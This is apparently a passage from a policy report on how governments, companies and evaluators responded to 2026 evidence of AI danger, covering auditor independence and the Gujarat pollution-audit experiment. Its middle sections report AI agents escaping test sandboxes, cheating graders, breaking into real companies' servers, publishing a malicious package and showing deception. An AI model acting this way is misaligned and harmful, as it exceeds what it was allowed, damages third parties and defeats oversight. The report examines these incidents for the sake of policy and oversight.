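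Even the evidence against flooding is incomplete, because it compares comments of equal length. That is the right way to find out who cites most densely, but it leaves out the most obvious way to flood an agency, which is to write more. In the model, doubling a comment's length goes with about 2.4 times as many citations, so a business comment twice the typical length would cite about as many sources as a university comment of typical length. Businesses also submitted 709 comments, more than any other group.

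The researchers think the low numbers conflict with industry's calls for evidence-based policy and suggest the calls may be a delaying tactic. The suggestion has some merit, since a company that wants rules to rest on evidence could be expected to supply some. But "business" here means any kind of firm, so an animation studio that wanted stricter copyright rules for AI would be in the same category as OpenAI. Showing hypocrisy would require comparing what particular companies demand with what they cite.

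Citation counts are also a poor measure of how much evidence a comment contains. A developer that submitted its own unpublished test results might cite nothing, yet tell an agency more than a university that cited twenty papers. In a survey of 115 former Environmental Protection Agency officials by Topazian and colleagues, which Tran and colleagues cite, respondents said they valued comments with data and technical recommendations. Citation counts also don't show whether a source supports the sentence it is attached to. Tran and colleagues call civil society groups "honest brokers" because they drew on many types of source, but a group could cite laws, studies and news stories that all support the same view.

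These data cannot show whether the citations influenced anyone. Many of the dockets never led to a rule, so there was no outcome to measure. Research on other subjects is mixed. Susan Webb Yackee and colleagues found that businesses had disproportionate influence on final rules. But Alexander Love analysed 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 and found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often mentioned comments from well-resourced groups only to reject them. A company may also have little need to persuade an agency in writing if it can meet senior officials or testify to Congress.

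A company can also influence an agency through someone else's comment. A university counts as an academic source even when it cites a paper that a technology company funded, or for which the company chose what data the researchers could see. In the example of the harmful product, even a conscientious university that cited a random sample of the 300 studies would draw about 70 percent of its citations from studies that found no harm.

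## Whether governments acted once evidence of danger appeared

Many people who wanted strong evidence before regulating AI implied that they would accept firmer rules once they had it. A lot of such evidence arrived in 2026, which makes the past two years a rough test of the three positions in this debate. If the demand for evidence was sincere, rules should have tightened. If the demand was a way to delay, the people making it should have started asking for more proof. If alarm leads to capture, the new rules should have favoured the leading companies.

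### Break-ins during tests

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face disclosed that someone had broken into its systems. Four days later OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own agents. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company had been testing models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks in which an agent must exploit software to retrieve a secret string. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the tasks, and some of those may have no solution.

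Agents stuck on these tasks reached the internet through the server that supplied their software packages. They shared the method on an improvised message board, then looked for answers on other companies' machines. Most had already got the right flag by cheating. They kept going because they wrongly believed that the grader also checked how they had found it, so the break-in did not improve their scores.

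The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). A security tool had raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on call let the test continue. A month earlier, another team had seen an agent using the message board. OpenAI therefore had some of the evidence nearly eight weeks before the public heard about it.

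Anthropic then searched about 141,000 of its own test transcripts. On 30 July it disclosed, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. In August, staff collecting transcripts for METR found a fourth case, from January. It had not been hidden, but nobody had known to look for it.

The worst case involved Claude Mythos 5, which was given a hacking exercise and told it had no internet access, although a misconfiguration had left it connected. It uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database.

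In July, Anthropic described the break-ins as closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to believe that their targets were part of a simulation. In September, it reported that the models' reasoning had been biased towards that belief. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model behaved much as before and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic deserves credit for correcting itself, but an official who had read only the July report would have underestimated the problem.

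Meta disclosed a similar break-in on 5 August. The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports that Irregular, the outside company running the test, had accidentally given a Meta model internet access. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also had an incident while comparing two simulated networks, using seven models over 122 runs. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access to match what a human attacker would have. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during that testing.

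All of these models were doing hacking exercises with some or all of their usual safeguards off. The break-ins are therefore weak evidence about ordinary use, and almost no evidence about biological weapons or the mass casualties that Lofgren had doubted in 2024. But they are very strong evidence that frontier models can break into real companies and sometimes do so when nobody has told them to. OpenAI called its own incident a "warning shot", and Anthropic admits that its tests before release had not revealed misalignment this severe.

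### The institute's hardest network

AISI uses simulated networks, which it calls ranges, to measure how well a model can attack a company without human help. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then built harder ranges in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in.

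On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models had compromised the network in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never compromised it. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs. That result is compatible with a true success rate as low as 78 percent, which would still be alarming.

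The conditions favoured the models because AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error had given the models extra access at the start. The result is therefore better evidence of what someone could do with a stolen copy, or with a future open model of the same ability, than of what a paying subscriber can do today.

It also matches OpenAI's assessment. Under the company's safety framework, a model reaches the "Critical" level if, for example, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached this level. A developer and a government tester therefore reached similar conclusions by different methods, which is about the strongest evidence available on this subject.

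### The state laws came first

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The law took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a report when they release a new frontier model. They must tell the state about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law also protects whistle-blowers and allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but it doesn't let the state block a release.

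Within months, the Hugging Face break-in exposed a possible gap in the law's definition of a critical safety incident. Most of the categories require death, injury or a catastrophe. A break-in that harms only computers and data would have to qualify under the remaining category, which covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls. The deception must happen outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and it must materially increase catastrophic risk. Lawyers could argue about whether the break-in meets these conditions. If it doesn't, a law written to produce evidence did not cover the most important evidence of its first year.

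In November 2026, Singer and colleagues listed several decisions that California still needed to get right, including how detailed the companies' frameworks should be and how officials should sort through incident reports. They think the state also needs to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. They view the law favourably overall. According to disclosures in the report, one of its writers has since moved to Anthropic and one of its advisers to OpenAI.

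New York loosened its RAISE Act before enacting it. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's SB 53. The changes removed the ban and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, a stricter deadline than California's usual one, but the duties don't start until 2027. SB 53 has also inspired a similar framework in Illinois.

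These laws fit the first prediction only loosely, because both states had settled on their approach before the 2026 break-ins. The laws do show that some politicians will accept a light rule on evidence they consider too weak for a heavy one, as the seventeen researchers had recommended.

### Washington's attempts to override the states

Federal politicians were meanwhile trying to stop states from regulating AI. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill containing a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, but the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. In an executive order in December 2025, President Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with burdensome ones. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, and California was still implementing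 SB 53 in November 2026.

Banning state AI laws without a federal rule to replace them is hard to reconcile with a sincere demand for evidence. California's SB 53 costs companies little and makes them disclose information that the federal government would need before it could write its own law. Supporters of the ban also argued that start-ups can't cope with fifty different sets of rules, which is a reasonable argument for one national disclosure law but not for having no such law at all.

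### From testing agreements to the White House accord

The administration began to change its position before the break-ins. In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test powerful models. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change from an approach that had put speed first to beat China. Less than a month earlier, Mythos Preview had shown what a model could do to a company network, so officials may have acted on evidence of capability without waiting for an attack.

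The next step, an executive order of 2 June, was weaker than planned. It asked companies to give the government early access to their models, but they could decline. According to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026), the final version allowed 30 days for the review, down from 90 in an earlier draft.

The federal government may have acted much more forcefully that month. *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026), a blog post, refers to the government "pulling the plug" on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models in June and to their return in July with officials involved. If that account is right, the administration was willing to restrict a model because of what it could do, and federal policy was not purely voluntary. However, a passing remark on a blog is not enough evidence to establish this.

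After Meta's disclosure in August, Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester wrote to Mark Zuckerberg to ask about the company's safeguards (Office of Senator Blunt Rochester, 2026). The main federal response came on 29 September, ten weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, when Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. A company should monitor its models during training and use, and make sure that they don't hack into systems in unintended ways. An internal team and an outside auditor or evaluator should each check that this monitoring works. An independent committee of the board should receive all their reports and make sure that someone fixes the problems.

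The list is serious, and its line about hacking responds directly to the events of the summer. It also includes outside audits similar to the yearly ones in SB 1047, a bill that OpenAI and Meta had opposed. Two years later both companies agreed to outside audits, but the accord creates no legal requirements. A company that ignores it only breaks a promise that Trump called "morally binding".

Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises the terms as an instruction to press ahead and "police yourselves". On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is accurate, self-policing had recently failed at OpenAI, one of the companies promising to do more of it. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils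 ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president nevertheless praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

The accord leaves open the possibility of turning its measures into law, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering this. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, so if the measures become law, six of the largest companies in the industry may end up writing the rules for everyone else.

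### Subpoenas under old laws

Some officials used powers they already had. In late August, the Alabama attorney general's office subpoenaed OpenAI about the Hugging Face break-in, and other state attorneys general asked the company to preserve documents, Axios reported. In October, the Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, according to CBS News. The commission reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents and safeguards.

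A company that receives a subpoena has to hand over the material or persuade a court that it doesn't have to, so these investigations could produce the kind of internal record that took decades to emerge in the tobacco case. They also lend some support to Casado's argument that existing law covers AI. But an investigator can usually ask only about a suspected violation, and neither subpoena sets out how a developer should contain its next model. Much of what the companies hand over may also stay confidential.

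### What Europe tightened and what it postponed

On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand information from developers, fine them, and evaluate, restrict or recall their models. These formal powers are much stronger than anything in SB 53. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported in December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI over the break-ins.

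The timing was mostly a coincidence, because the EU had fixed that date in 2024. Any investigation would be a response to the 2026 evidence, but the EU did not create the power to investigate because of that evidence.

The same summer, the EU postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, which had been due to start in August 2026. The duties will now start in December 2027 for systems used in areas such as hiring and credit, and in August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery. In November 2025, the Commission had proposed a delay, mainly because the technical standards that companies would need were not ready. Lofgren had made a similar complaint about SB 1047, which is fair because companies can't comply with standards that haven't been written.

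Still, the postponement counts against the expectation that rules will follow the evidence. Discrimination by automated systems is one of the better documented harms of AI. Europe delayed the rules for harms already observed but kept to its timetable for the models whose worst dangers are still largely forecasts. Lobbying and worries about competitiveness may have influenced this more than the state of the evidence did.

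### Delays by the companies

The developers acted faster than the legislatures. OpenAI locked away the model that had driven the break-in and delayed its largest runs of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It also postponed Astra. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI later shelved a version called GPT-6.1 Astra after tests found more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November.

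Anthropic's chief executive announced on 30 November that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days.

The companies gave something up by delaying these models, though nobody had proved that the models would hurt anyone. So the developers were again acting on weaker evidence than many of their allies want legislators to require. But a company that delays a model voluntarily can also release it whenever it chooses. Basu notes that on the day OpenAI signed the accord, it announced products meant to make AI more persistent and independent.

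### What people who had asked for evidence did next

Newsom does fairly well on this test. A year after vetoing SB 1047, he signed SB 53, which followed much of the advice in the report he had commissioned. But the evidence of catastrophic danger had not become dramatically stronger in that year. The bill had changed more than the evidence, since SB 53 dropped the ban on unreasonably risky releases, the shutdown requirement and the compulsory audits. He may have wanted better grounds for a rule, or he may have wanted a lighter rule.

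Sacks called Anthropic's warnings fear-mongering in 2025, but after the break-ins he didn't ask for more proof. According to Basu, he wrote on X that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump's leadership. He treated the accord as the end of the matter, while Amodei, who signed it, called it only "a start". The two men now agreed that the problem was serious enough for a White House ceremony, but disagreed about whether a promise was enough.

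In May, before OpenAI's disclosure, Narayanan and Kapoor had already shifted slightly, accepting that limiting access to advanced systems might help against cyberattacks in the short run. It is unclear whether the break-ins changed their views further, or whether they changed Lofgren's or Casado's. It would be unfair to call any of them sincere or stalling without their own statements on the subject. Lofgren could also say, without contradicting herself, that the evidence she asked for concerned mass casualties and that nobody has produced it.

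### Which prediction fits best

It helps to separate what officials decided before OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July from what they did afterwards:

| Measure | Decided | What it obliges a developer to do |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Before | Publish and follow a safety framework, report critical incidents |
| RAISE Act | Before | Much the same, from 2027 |
| Federal testing agreements and June order | Before | Only what it agrees to |
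| EU powers over general-purpose models | Before | Supply information, accept evaluation, comply with restrictions |
| State and FTC subpoenas | Mostly after | Hand over documents or contest the demand |
| White House accord | After | Nothing enforceable |

All the new binding rules in the table came before the break-ins. The only responses afterwards were investigations under old laws and a voluntary promise. So the topics that policy addressed followed the evidence quite closely, but policy hardly became more binding as the evidence appeared.

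That is poor support for the first prediction, but it may be too early to judge. OpenAI made its disclosure less than five months before the start of December. Suppose a sincere government had a 10 percent chance of passing a binding law in that time, and a stalling government had a 1 percent chance. If we initially thought the two equally likely, the lack of a law should lower our estimate that the government is sincere only from 50 to about 48 percent.

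The second prediction, that the standard of proof would rise, fits less well than critics of the demand for evidence might have expected. The White House instead changed its argument, accepting that models had broken into real systems but saying that the companies could deal with it. Tobacco companies made a similar change when they went from denying the danger to saying that everyone had known about it, although the AI companies disclosed these incidents themselves. Someone who wants to delay a rule can demand proof, then switch to another argument when that stops working.

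Little evidence so far points to capture through strict rules, either. SB 53 exempts smaller developers, and a start-up can ignore the accord. The federal record fits capture through weak rules better. A review period shrank from 90 days to 30, which Politico, quoted by Semafor, described as a victory for the AI industry. The companies then got an accord acceptable to them and a role in writing the standards. Under Carpenter's test, this evidence is only suggestive, because nobody has shown that industry pressure caused these outcomes or that the public interest required something else.

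Competition with China could explain much of the same record. Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026), and he has vowed not to "stifle" the technology. A president who mainly wanted to stay ahead would accept audits that didn't slow companies down and resist anything that did, regardless of evidence or lobbying. National security may explain the testing agreements, since the government has its own reasons to examine a model that can break into networks early.

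In an AP-NORC poll published in October, 64 percent of American adults said AI was developing too fast and 8 percent said too slowly. If officials had followed public opinion, the rules would probably have been tighter. But the accord came five weeks before the midterm elections, and a signing ceremony is a quick way to show voters concern. Democrats won both houses of Congress and take control in January 2027, so it is too early to tell whether the new Congress will act.

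The federal record fits weak-rule capture slightly better than it fits a sincere government moving slowly, but competition with China explains it about as well as either. California's record fits the sincere reading better, provided that the rule is light. It is clearer that evidence alone did not produce binding rules quickly, even when the companies themselves supplied it and called it a warning. Anyone who argues for waiting because governments will act once the evidence is in has to explain why the next warning would work better. A law that turned the accord's four layers into enforceable duties would be a good answer if it exempted small developers, but without that exemption it would be the first strong evidence for Sacks's theory.

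## Rules that produce evidence and limit who controls it

An enforceable version of the accord would still leave open what auditors may see, who chooses them and what happens when a company withholds the evidence they need. Economists have tested one of the many proposed answers in a randomised experiment on pollution from Indian factories, but most of the others have little or no evidence behind them yet.

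### Fifteen ways to get evidence from developers

In February 2025 Casper and colleagues proposed 15 objectives for AI laws, none of which depends on knowing which dangers are real. Nine would make developers produce records, from registering a model to describing how they would shut it down. Three would help outsiders use or add to those records, by publishing them, letting courts compare different developers' records, and protecting whistle-blowers. The other three are a government AI institute, incident reports and labels on AI-generated content.

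They then checked which objectives Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, South Korea, the UK and the US had already adopted:

| Objective | Adopted by February 2025 | Partly adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Government AI institute | Canada, EU, South Korea, UK, US | – |
| Registration of frontier models | China, EU, South Korea | – |
| Basic facts about each model | EU | China, South Korea |
| Internal risk assessments | EU, South Korea | China |
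| Independent risk assessments | – | China, EU, South Korea |
| Plans to reduce risks | EU | China, South Korea |
| Monitoring after release | EU | – |
| Records of security measures | EU | China |
| Records of computing power | – | EU |
| Records of shutdown procedures | – | EU |
| Access to records for officials and the public | – | China, EU, South Korea |
| Comparison of developers' records in court | – | – |
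| Labels on AI-generated content | China | EU, South Korea |
| Whistle-blower protection | China, EU | – |
| Incident reports | EU | – |

Of the 15 objectives, the EU had adopted nine in full and five in part. The US, the UK and Canada had only set up an institute. Brazil had enacted none, though a bill that had passed its senate covered several. The table shows only what the laws contained, not what companies had to do. For example, the European Commission couldn't enforce the EU's rules on general-purpose models until August 2026.

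American states have since filled some of the gaps. California's SB 53 covers risk plans, incident reports and whistle-blowers. Illinois has gone further on independent checks, which no jurisdiction fully required in 2025. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The law will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries from January 2028. In the EU, companies that sign the code of practice for general-purpose AI must already give qualified outside evaluators adequate access, information and time.

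The revenue threshold in the Illinois law addresses much of the worry about cost. A yearly audit costing $5 million, about what METR said one of its main lines of work could use in 2026, would take at most 1 percent of the revenue of any company the law covers. A delayed release might cost more than the audit, but a compliance audit doesn't by itself require a delay.

The worry about creeping regulation is better supported. Casper and colleagues concede that rules and liability tend to grow and that this can hurt companies. Within a year of California's disclosure law, Illinois had added mandatory audits. But New York dropped a ban on risky releases and cut its fines before its law took effect. So far, disclosure has led to more checking but not to bans.

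Liability is harder to deal with because lawyers can use a company's own records against it. Letting courts compare developers' records would reward careful developers, but this is the only objective on the list that no jurisdiction had adopted even in part.

### A threshold for weapons advice

Records of a danger help only if somebody acts on them. An if-then commitment specifies that action in advance. Transformer gives an example from Holden Karnofsky, one of the people who developed the idea. The threshold is the ability to replace an expert adviser on making chemical or biological weapons, and the developer tests each new model for it. The developer may release a model that reaches the threshold only if even a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice, and must store the model so securely that terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. If no model reaches the threshold,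 the developer only has to make a plan and run the tests.

Unclear test results are the difficult case. They don't trigger a rule that requires safeguards only once a model shows a dangerous capability, but they do trigger one that requires safeguards unless the company can rule the capability out. Anthropic followed the second kind of rule when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It hadn't established that the model could meaningfully help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but it couldn't rule this out as it had for earlier models, so it activated stronger protections against misuse and theft.

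That put the burden of proof on the people who wanted to release the model with lighter protection. The precaution was also fairly mild, since customers still got the model. The same reasoning would be much harder to accept for a ban, because no developer can rule out every danger.

But Anthropic had set the threshold, run the tests and judged the results itself. This is normal. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, explains in its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) that companies' internal teams usually assess both what a model can do and whether the safeguards are good enough, and that outsiders may confirm or add to this work "where appropriate".

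Companies can also revise their commitments. In April 2025 OpenAI changed its safety framework so that it could adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change and to check that the overall risk didn't rise meaningfully. The change has some logic, because one company's restraint achieves less if customers can get the same dangerous help elsewhere, but it also lets the least careful developer influence how careful the others are.

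A government could take over some of these decisions. Transformer prefers a law that requires companies to adopt commitments and keep them but lets the companies choose the details, because nobody yet knows enough to set the right thresholds in a statute. Officials could then punish a company for quietly breaking its commitments, but they would still have little say over commitments that were weak to begin with.

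Anthropic has also suggested a threshold for government action. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes a draft bill that Anthropic floated to Congress, under which the government would act only if an evaluation found an "imminent catastrophic risk" from an AI-enabled biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control that could kill 50 or more people or cause $1 billion in damage.

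This is a much higher standard than the one Anthropic applied to Claude Opus 4. Anthropic added safeguards because it couldn't rule a danger out, whereas the bill would require someone to find that a catastrophe was imminent. A government that overrides a company should perhaps need better evidence than a company that adds safeguards to its own product. But if the government can't act until someone makes that finding, much of the advantage of passing the law early is lost.

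### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Whoever sets a threshold needs honest measurements to compare with it. The best evidence on how to get them from private auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where many polluting factories have had to hire an auditor every year since 1996. The auditor visits three times a year, measures the pollution and reports to the state regulator.

The system worked badly, despite good safeguards against dishonesty on paper. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, couldn't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report. But Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind of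 plant in the study, cost around 40,000. Many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements they reported.

Working with the regulator, the economists randomly placed about half of 473 plants in a different system for the audit years 2009 and 2010. It changed four things:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
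- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the colleges' readings earned more.

Under the old system, 29 percent of audit readings falsely showed a plant to be within the legal limit. Many of these false readings were just below the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention. The new system reduced false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent.

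In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. These firms reported more truthfully when the plant they were inspecting did not hire and pay them, so the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

Plants under the new system also polluted less. A separate survey about six months after the last audits found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in these plants than in other plants, enough to move a plant from the middle of the range to about the 42nd percentile if readings followed a bell curve. The dirtiest plants improved most, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them.

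Accurate reports changed what the plants did because a regulator with real powers was likely to act on an unfavorable one. Few governments could currently do much with an unfavorable report about an AI model, and developers often don't respond publicly to one.

The experiment is a limited guide to AI. Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes together, so nobody can tell how much random assignment would achieve without the repeat visits or the higher pay. The researchers raised the money themselves, so they didn't test whether companies would pay a compulsory fee. Two competent AI evaluators may also disagree about what to measure, whereas a second pollution team can measure the same chimney again.

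### Paying without choosing

Kalkar and colleagues proposed a similar separation for AI in November 2026. They want governments to license independent verification organisations, private bodies that would check whether an AI system meets set requirements. Companies would pay compulsory fees into a common fund, and a separate administrator would choose and pay the evaluator. A company could object to an evaluator with a documented conflict of interest or a missing qualification, but couldn't pick one it preferred.

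They cite credit ratings as a warning. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another. The closest model for the fund is the board that oversees American company auditors. The law requires public companies to help pay for the board.

The proposal would also limit selective reporting. Evaluators would record their questions and methods before testing and explain any later changes, much as researchers register a drug trial. If a company withheld something important, the evaluator could report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion.

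But a company that expects a bad result would prefer a finding of insufficient evidence to one of danger. Kalkar and colleagues treat findings as evidence and leave the consequences to regulators and courts. A law would therefore have to set the consequences of missing evidence. It could, for example, require the same safeguards as after a failed test until the company supplied the information.

Another important difference from the Gujarat system is that the administrator could choose among competing bids as well as rotate evaluators. Evaluators that bid repeatedly might learn what the administrator likes. The administrator, the licensing body and most of the other institutions the plan needs don't exist yet. Two of the plan's four authors work at Humane Intelligence, a company that could presumably seek evaluation work. That doesn't make the plan wrong, but it is relevant to their argument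 that evaluations should cover many ordinary uses of AI as well as frontier models.

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) proposes that governments set the outcomes they want, license private regulators and require each company to choose one and buy its services. Competition would encourage the regulators to invent better methods, and a government could revoke the licence of any regulator that didn't achieve those outcomes. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which would be a customer in such a market.

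Gujarat's certified auditors misreported for years, which is a bad precedent for relying on licences. Hadfield and Clark would have the government check results much more actively, which could work for fraudulent bank transactions because officials can count them. It would work poorly for a catastrophe that has never happened, because lenient and strict regulators would have the same clean record until one occurred.

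The laws passed so far mostly don't specify who chooses the evaluators. According to Kalkar and colleagues, California's SB 813, enacted in September 2026, lets organisations apply for official recognition as evaluators but doesn't require developers to use them. Connecticut has a pilot programme for up to five such organisations. Illinois will require audits by people who are competent and financially independent of frontier companies, but its law doesn't name an authority to approve them. Developers will commission these audits themselves, so Illinois could end up with something close to Gujarat's old system.

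The FRONTIER AI Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July, would require organisations licensed through the Commerce Department to assess the largest developers every six months.

### The evaluators' own standard

Evaluators have written rules for themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum published AEF-1, a standard and checklist, in December 2025, according to *Governance*, a page by Transluce, the evaluator that founded and chairs the Forum.

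In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) scored 20 evaluation reports on frontier systems from 0 to 2 for how thoroughly they covered various subjects. The average was 1.25 for what the evaluation covered, 0.35 for access and resources, and 0.15 for how the evaluators were chosen and who paid them, where 17 of the 20 reports scored zero. Some were developers' reports on their own models, so readers could guess who chose and paid the evaluators, but the outside evaluators' reports scored no better.

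METR, SecureBio and Transluce were early users of AEF-1. In September 2026 the Forum followed it with an open letter about evaluators who work inside AI companies. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets out five conditions:

- Evaluators should be independent and have full editorial control.
- Each company should take in several organisations with different expertise and viewpoints.
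- Evaluators should be able to publish their methods, findings and terms of access, with only limited and temporary redactions.
- Companies should not retaliate over unflattering results, and evaluators' funding should survive such results.
- Evaluators should have the same access as the company's own senior risk assessors.

The signatories evidently agree on how to collect evidence, though some disagree about how much of it a law needs. They include Arvind Narayanan, who thinks forecasts of AI catastrophe are too unreliable to guide policy, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. Stephen Casper also signed, as did Yejin Choi and Daniel Ho, two of the seventeen researchers his paper had criticised.

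*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) identifies five gaps in AEF-1. AEF-1's employment question covers only whether evaluators work for the developer or a direct competitor at the time of the evaluation, so it misses people who have recently left or are discussing a job there. One evaluator on METR's assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job, and the checklist was still correctly marked "No". The journal *PNAS*, by contrast, asks authors about the previous 48 months.

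The standard also doesn't expressly stop a developer's competitor from controlling the evaluator. In November 2026 OpenAI named Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors, and Anthropic had invested in Goodfire the year before. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it. Bak-Coleman doesn't claim that Anthropic controls Goodfire. He also complains that the standard is too lenient about ties to family, friends and colleagues, can't address the hope of future access, and lets donors keep their stakes in AI companies undisclosed.

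Most of these gaps look easy to narrow. The Forum could add a four-year look-back and ask about job offers. It could also adopt American heart specialists' rule that guideline panel members with ties to a competing product may join the discussion but not vote on the affected recommendations.

Future access is the exception, because an evaluator that discloses its hope of being invited back still has an incentive to please the company. The Forum's letter forbids payment that depends on an evaluator's findings, but an evaluator on a fixed fee may still want to be hired again. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* adds that many assessors are small, so losing a client hurts them more. Taking the choice of evaluator away from the company, as the researchers did in Gujarat, would address this more directly than a longer checklist.

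### Protecting researchers nobody invited

Some researchers would rather test models without needing an invitation. Testing a model's safeguards often requires trying to break them, which may violate the company's terms of use. The company could close the researchers' accounts or threaten to sue.

A safe harbour is a promise, in law or in a company's policy, not to punish research done in good faith. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* reports a call for this protection at a workshop on outside evaluations. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends safe harbours only for people who follow established good practice, so that careless people remain liable for the harm they do. Casper and colleagues suggest a smaller first step of requiring developers to state whether they have a safe harbour policy.

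Kalkar and colleagues report that a federal discussion draft from June 2026, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would instead protect licensed evaluators, making them immune from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. The immunity would cover a licensed firm that carelessly approved a dangerous model, but not a student who tested the same model without a licence.

### How each remedy could be captured

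Only the Gujarat system has been through a randomised trial, and that trial had nothing to do with AI. Some of the other remedies are already law or common practice, but that shows only that people will adopt them. Each also gives somebody a new opportunity to bend the rules:

| Remedy | Where people have tried it | How somebody could capture it |
|---|---|---|
| Duties to report and keep records | Laws in several jurisdictions | Companies get lawmakers to define incidents narrowly, or file documents too vague to use |
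| If-then commitments | AI companies; California makes large developers publish and follow a safety framework | Developers put the threshold just above what their models can do, or move it when a model gets close |
| Auditors assigned at random and paid from a common fund | Polluting factories in Gujarat | Industry influences which auditors qualify for the list |
| Licensed verification organisations | Early programmes in California and Connecticut; compulsory fund only proposed | Established evaluators write entry rules that keep out critics |
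| AEF-1 and the Forum's conditions | A few evaluators use AEF-1 | Evaluators overlook the ties they have themselves |
| Safe harbours for AI research | Mostly proposals | Companies decide whose research counts as being in good faith |

Licensing is the riskiest of these if only a few organisations can qualify, because a rule that requires experience with frontier models could exclude the outsiders who are most needed. Under Connecticut's programme, a company that passes can also use the result to support its case in a civil lawsuit. This legal protection would give companies more reason to look for a lenient evaluator.

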